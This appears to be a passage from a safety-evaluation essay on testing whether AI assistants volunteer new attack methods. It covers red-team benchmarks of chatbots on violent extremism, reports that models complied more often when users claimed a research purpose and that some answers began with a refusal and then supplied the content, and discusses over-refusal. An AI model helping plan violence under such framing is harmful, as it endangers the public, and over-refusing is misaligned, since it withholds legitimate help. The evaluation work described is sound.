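If the assistant had no rule about novelty and followed its other rules perfectly, it would share every sentence and withhold every set of instructions, so novelty would have no effect. The other three candidate rules (do not volunteer, weigh selectively and restrict everything new) would all make it withhold the new sentence, at least when the attack is easy to carry out, so the basic test cannot distinguish among these three.

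Two further versions of the test can show whether an assistant follows the rule. In one, the user has already described the method, and in the other, the attack is very hard to carry out and would do limited damage. The table shows the predicted gap, in percentage points, between new and known methods when the description is one sentence long.

| Rule | Easy attack, not raised by the user | Easy attack, described by the user | Hard and limited attack, not raised by the user |
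|---|---|---|---|
| No novelty term | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Do not volunteer | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Weigh selectively | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Restrict everything new | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Real results will fall between these values. In the invented data, the assistant still volunteered the new idea in 20 of 50 cases, so it had only partly learned the rule.

An assistant that volunteers no new ideas in 50 attempts could still have a true failure rate of about 6%. In the earlier invented example, where the assistant gets 250 questions a day about attacking crowds, that would mean 15 new ideas a day. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, a developer would need about 3,000 attempts without a failure.

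### Deciding what counts as new

The notes for the imaginary country specify which methods are new. For real conversations, a developer could use a panel of experts, a search for earlier mentions, or a grader model to judge whether a method is new.

A panel could include police officers, threat assessors and crime reporters. Its members should estimate how many people intending an attack would already have considered the method, since nearly everything may be familiar to the experts. The developer should then measure how far the members agree, usually with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Suleymanov and colleagues tested their CourtGuard grader on answers that three people had labelled as harmful or harmless, with a kappa of 0.786. If half of the answers were harmful, any two of the labellers would have agreed on about 89% of them. Agreement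 on novelty could well be lower, because the labellers were applying a written safety policy to text in front of them, while the panel would have to estimate what strangers know.

When new ideas are rare, raters can agree on a high percentage of ideas but still agree little more than they would by chance. Suppose each of two raters marks 5% of ideas as new and they agree on 92% of all ideas. They would agree on 90.5% by chance, so kappa is only about 0.16.

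Raters can also agree with each other and still be wrong. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out research ideas about language models. A language model had produced 24 of the ideas, and human experts had produced the other 19. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each project and were not allowed to substantially change the proposed method. Experts who did not know where an idea came from scored it from 1 to 10 before and after the project was carried out.

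| Average score | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty, AI ideas | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Novelty, human ideas | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.01 |
| Effectiveness, AI ideas | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Effectiveness, human ideas | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 |

The AI ideas at first scored clearly higher than the human ideas on novelty, but ended slightly lower, by an amount that could be due to chance. The scores for human ideas barely changed, so reviewers had not simply become stricter about novelty. Si and colleagues found that reviewers of the finished projects considered more factors and noticed weaknesses that earlier reviewers had missed.

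A panel that reads a short description of an AI's attack idea may therefore overrate both how new it is and how well it would work, and nobody can carry out the attack to correct the scores. These errors would make an assistant too cautious rather than too permissive. The ideas in the study came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, so the gap may differ for current models.

Searching for earlier mentions is more objective, but the searcher has to start from the user's original question and record whether Method A turns up, because anybody who searches for Method A by name already has the idea. The searcher should also count news reports of attacks separately from specialist documents.

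Grader models can score far more answers than a panel can. *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (2025) describes Aymara AI, a system that turns a written policy into test prompts and scores the answers with an AI rater. Its developers checked the rater against human judgements. *SpecEval* (2025) tests whether models follow their own makers' published rules. A developer could use the same approach to test whether an assistant follows a novelty rule or the WHO's advice on unusual suicide methods.

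The Aymara results also suggest that the policy affects the score. The 20 models averaged 95.7% for safety on misinformation, a well-established subject, but only 24.3% on privacy and impersonation. The paper describes the areas where models did badly as more complex or less clearly specified. A rule about novelty is likely to be both, so a low score might reflect a vague policy rather than a dangerous assistant. Developers can check by asking several people to apply the policy to the same answers. If they can't agree, the policy needs rewriting before anyone trains on it.

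A practical test would have a grader model score every answer, compare its scores with a news search, and send the disagreements to a small panel.

### Existing tests

The Christchurch Call Foundation's Elevate benchmark tests 11 chatbots on conversations that could lead a user towards violence. The foundation supports commitments that governments and technology companies made after a terrorist attacked two mosques in New Zealand in 2019. In some scenarios, a simulated user looks for information about an extremist subject, and the chatbot should recognise when to refuse or give only part of an answer. In others, the user expresses a grievance, and the chatbot should avoid making it more extreme. Jankowicz (2026) discusses the benchmark with one of its creators in *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*

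In *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, Windeler and Rice explain how the foundation and its partner, Digital Public Square, built the test. They based the users' messages on research into public sources, and a panel of experts checked that the messages were realistic. Human and AI judges then scored whole conversations, with the experts' scores as the standard. Whole conversations matter because safeguards can fail as a chat gets longer. The four-group test uses a single question, so it would miss an assistant that reveals a new idea only after several follow-ups.

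Elevate's most basic criterion covers ideological material that a chatbot brings up on its own, as well as material it endorses. This is similar to a rule against volunteering methods, except that it applies to motives. A chatbot could reject a user's ideology, meet the criterion and still describe Method A.

A chatbot fails an Elevate scenario if most of the judges fail it. The foundation did not require unanimity because experts disagree about where harm begins in these conversations. Majority rule is sensible for a single pass mark, but it counts a narrow majority the same as complete agreement. The published results of a novelty test should include how the judges split, since the split shows which parts of the rule are unclear.

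Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit organisation, measures something closer to counterfactual contribution. *Guardrails Under Test* describes its pilot, which graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models. For each prompt, the testers used automated web searches to collect what a competent person could find in a similar amount of time, then graded how far the model's answer went beyond it. About a third of the answers gave real help that an ordinary search would not. (Two of the 27 were test versions without safety training, which raises the average.)

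When testers gave research as their reason instead of an intention to cause harm, the models fulfilled 42% of requests, up from 17%, although the technical content was the same. The models fully refused 57% of the time. Another 15% of answers began with a refusal or warning but then supplied the content. A grader who read only the opening sentences would have put the refusal rate at 72%.

The comparison with web searches could show whether an idea is new, but only for open-ended questions. If the prompt already names a technique, the answer only adds detail. An assistant that withholds instructions but volunteers new ideas would score well on a benchmark made mostly of such prompts.

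*Almost two-thirds of AI systems fail terrorism-related safety tests* (Kitson, 2026) reports that by October the organisation had tested more than 130 systems with hundreds of prompts, and 60% of the systems failed. The pilot's figure of a third is a share of answers, while the later figure is a share of systems, so the difference doesn't show that safety got worse. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports a similar test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN, in which researchers posed as 13-year-old boys. Eight of the 10 chatbots were willing to help plan violence, and only one reliably discouraged it. Both tests mainly measure whether systems assist with a plan, which is also the most common problem in the known cases.

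### OpenAI's score for innovation

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an experiment that included an attempt to score new ideas. The participants were 50 biology experts and 50 students. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. Every participant worked on five tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, beginning with ideation.

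A specialist who did not know whether participants had used GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and "innovation", which meant finding a new approach, including one the scoring guide did not anticipate. A second specialist confirmed the scores, and a model checked them again. Average accuracy was higher with GPT-4, by 0.88 points for expert participants and 0.25 for students, but the differences were not statistically significant. Innovation scores were low with or without GPT-4.

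That result is weak evidence of whether a model would volunteer a new method. OpenAI suggested that participants used well-known techniques because the tasks did not require new ones. The study was designed mainly to measure access to information about known threats, and GPT-4 was much less capable than the models of late 2026. The scoring method is still useful. A modern version could ask open questions and compare the ideas people produce with and without an assistant. It would need strict security, because a successful participant would have created the kind of idea the rule is meant to contain.

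### Measuring over-refusal

An assistant could pass any of these tests by refusing everything. In the four-group test, the group with a known method in one sentence guards against this, since the assistant should nearly always share that method. But 50 prompts about attacks don't test how the assistant handles history lessons, novels or news summaries, so developers also need separate tests of harmless requests.

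XSTest is one such test, with safe content that a system could mistake for harmful content. Suleymanov and colleagues used 180 items from it to compare safety graders, and the best classified 98% correctly. Another grader, ShieldGemma 9B, classified 76% correctly, but its F1 score, which gives no credit for passing harmless items, was only 0.15. Together, the two figures imply that it made about 43 errors and correctly flagged about four harmful items, so most of its correct classifications were harmless items it passed.

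A test set for the novelty rule should include famous attacks, attacks possible only in a fantasy world, weaknesses the user has described, and harmless requests for originality, such as an unusual plot for a comedy. The rule should not affect the assistant's answers to any of these.

To check whether training has made answers vaguer, a developer can list ten points that a good answer about protecting a venue should contain, and count how many appear before and after training. If the average fell from eight to six, the answers would have lost a quarter of their useful content. Counting refusals would miss this loss if the assistant still answered every question.

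### Rare attackers and false alarms

A filter can do well on a test and still be wrong about nearly everyone it flags. Suppose an assistant has a million chats about attacks, and 0.1% of the users are malicious. The filter catches 80% of the malicious chats and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones.

| | Chats | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 1,000 | 800 |
| Harmless | 999,000 | 49,950 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 50,750 |

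Only 800 of the 50,750 flags (1.6%) are right. On a test set with equal numbers of malicious and harmless chats, 94% of the same filter's flags would be right. The share is lower in real use because malicious users are so rare that even a small error rate among everyone else produces most of the flags.

Reducing false alarms helps more than catching a few more attackers. If the filter caught every malicious chat but still flagged 5% of the others, 2.0% of its flags would be right. If it still caught 80% but wrongly flagged only 0.5%, 13.8% would be right. A further review can also raise this share. If reviewers recognised 90% of the malicious chats flagged by the original filter and wrongly confirmed 2% of the harmless ones, they would confirm 720 malicious chats and 999 harmless ones, so 42% of the confirmed flags would be right. At five minutes a chat, though, the review would take more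 than 4,200 hours.

The response to a flag should therefore depend on how much it would hurt a harmless user. Leaving a sentence out of each of 49,950 harmless answers does little damage, but closing 49,950 accounts or reporting those users to the police would do a great deal. These numbers support the request American prosecutors made to AI companies in December 2026, that a human review serious threats before they go to the police.

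A rule against volunteering new ideas has the advantage that it applies to everyone, so nobody has to identify the malicious users. But a grader that looks for new ideas would have the same problem with false positives. If 1% of a million answers contain a new idea, a grader with the same error rates would flag 8,000 answers correctly and 49,500 by mistake, so only 14% of its flags would be right.

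### Keeping the test from spreading ideas

A realistic test of novelty needs a collection of attack ideas that nobody has used, and a leaked copy would spread the kind of ideas the rule is meant to contain. The answers are dangerous too, because an open question with no notes may lead the model to produce an idea that the testers had not thought of. Testers therefore have to protect or delete the results as carefully as the prompts.

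In its 2024 study, OpenAI withheld the list of tasks and the scoring guide because they could be information hazards. It vetted the participants and supervised their sessions. Each task concerned a different process and a different biological agent, so no participant worked through a complete plan. A panel on attack ideas could use the same approach by showing each member only a few of the ideas.

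Harmless stand-ins such as the imaginary country avoid most of the danger, and researchers elsewhere can use them to repeat the test. But an assistant can read in the notes which methods are new, which it can't do in a real conversation, and it may easily recognize an artificial scenario as a test. If assistants that do well on the stand-ins also do well on a small restricted set of realistic cases, most testing can use the stand-ins. Developers should keep some stand-ins unpublished, since a future model might have seen the published ones during training.

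Feffer and colleagues argue that testers should disclose their instructions, because nobody can interpret the results without them. A developer can keep only the ideas secret and publish the policy, the design, the wording around each idea, the number of prompts and the agreement between raters. An independent body with access to the restricted set could then confirm that the developer has described it fairly.

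### Test scores and real attacks

No benchmark measures how many attacks an assistant causes or prevents. Two studies of novices in biology suggest that even a test of practical ability can be a poor guide to what people will manage to do. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered questions and did computer-based tasks from eight benchmarks. Those who used language models were about four times as accurate as those who did not.

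The results were different in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the largest randomised trial of its kind. Access to language models did not improve novices' chances of completing the trial's main sequence of tasks, although it helped them get started and progress further. Few people in either group finished, so the trial could have missed a real benefit. Newer models might also help more. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Some laboratory skills, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy, are difficult to learn from text.

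A test score can overstate the danger of a hard attack such as Method B, because a correct answer does not give somebody the skill to use it. Method A needs very little skill, so the gap between knowing about it and being able to use it is much smaller. But a test that records whether the assistant mentioned Method A cannot show whether anyone would act on it.

Counting real attacks would not settle the question either. Jenkins and Butterworth recorded 35 vehicle attacks worldwide in 2018, and chance alone would typically change such a count by about six from one year to the next. A rule that prevented one or two attacks a year would not produce a detectable change in the count.

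Records of individual cases can provide some of the missing evidence. Tech Against Terrorism (2026) has recorded over 30 publicly known cases of terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence in which an AI tool gave practical help, and links them to more than 70 deaths. These figures do not show how many of the attacks would have happened without AI. But investigators who obtain an attacker's chat logs could record whether the user or the assistant first mentioned the method, and whether anyone had used that method before. If they did this consistently, researchers could see how often an attack begins with an idea the assistant volunteered.
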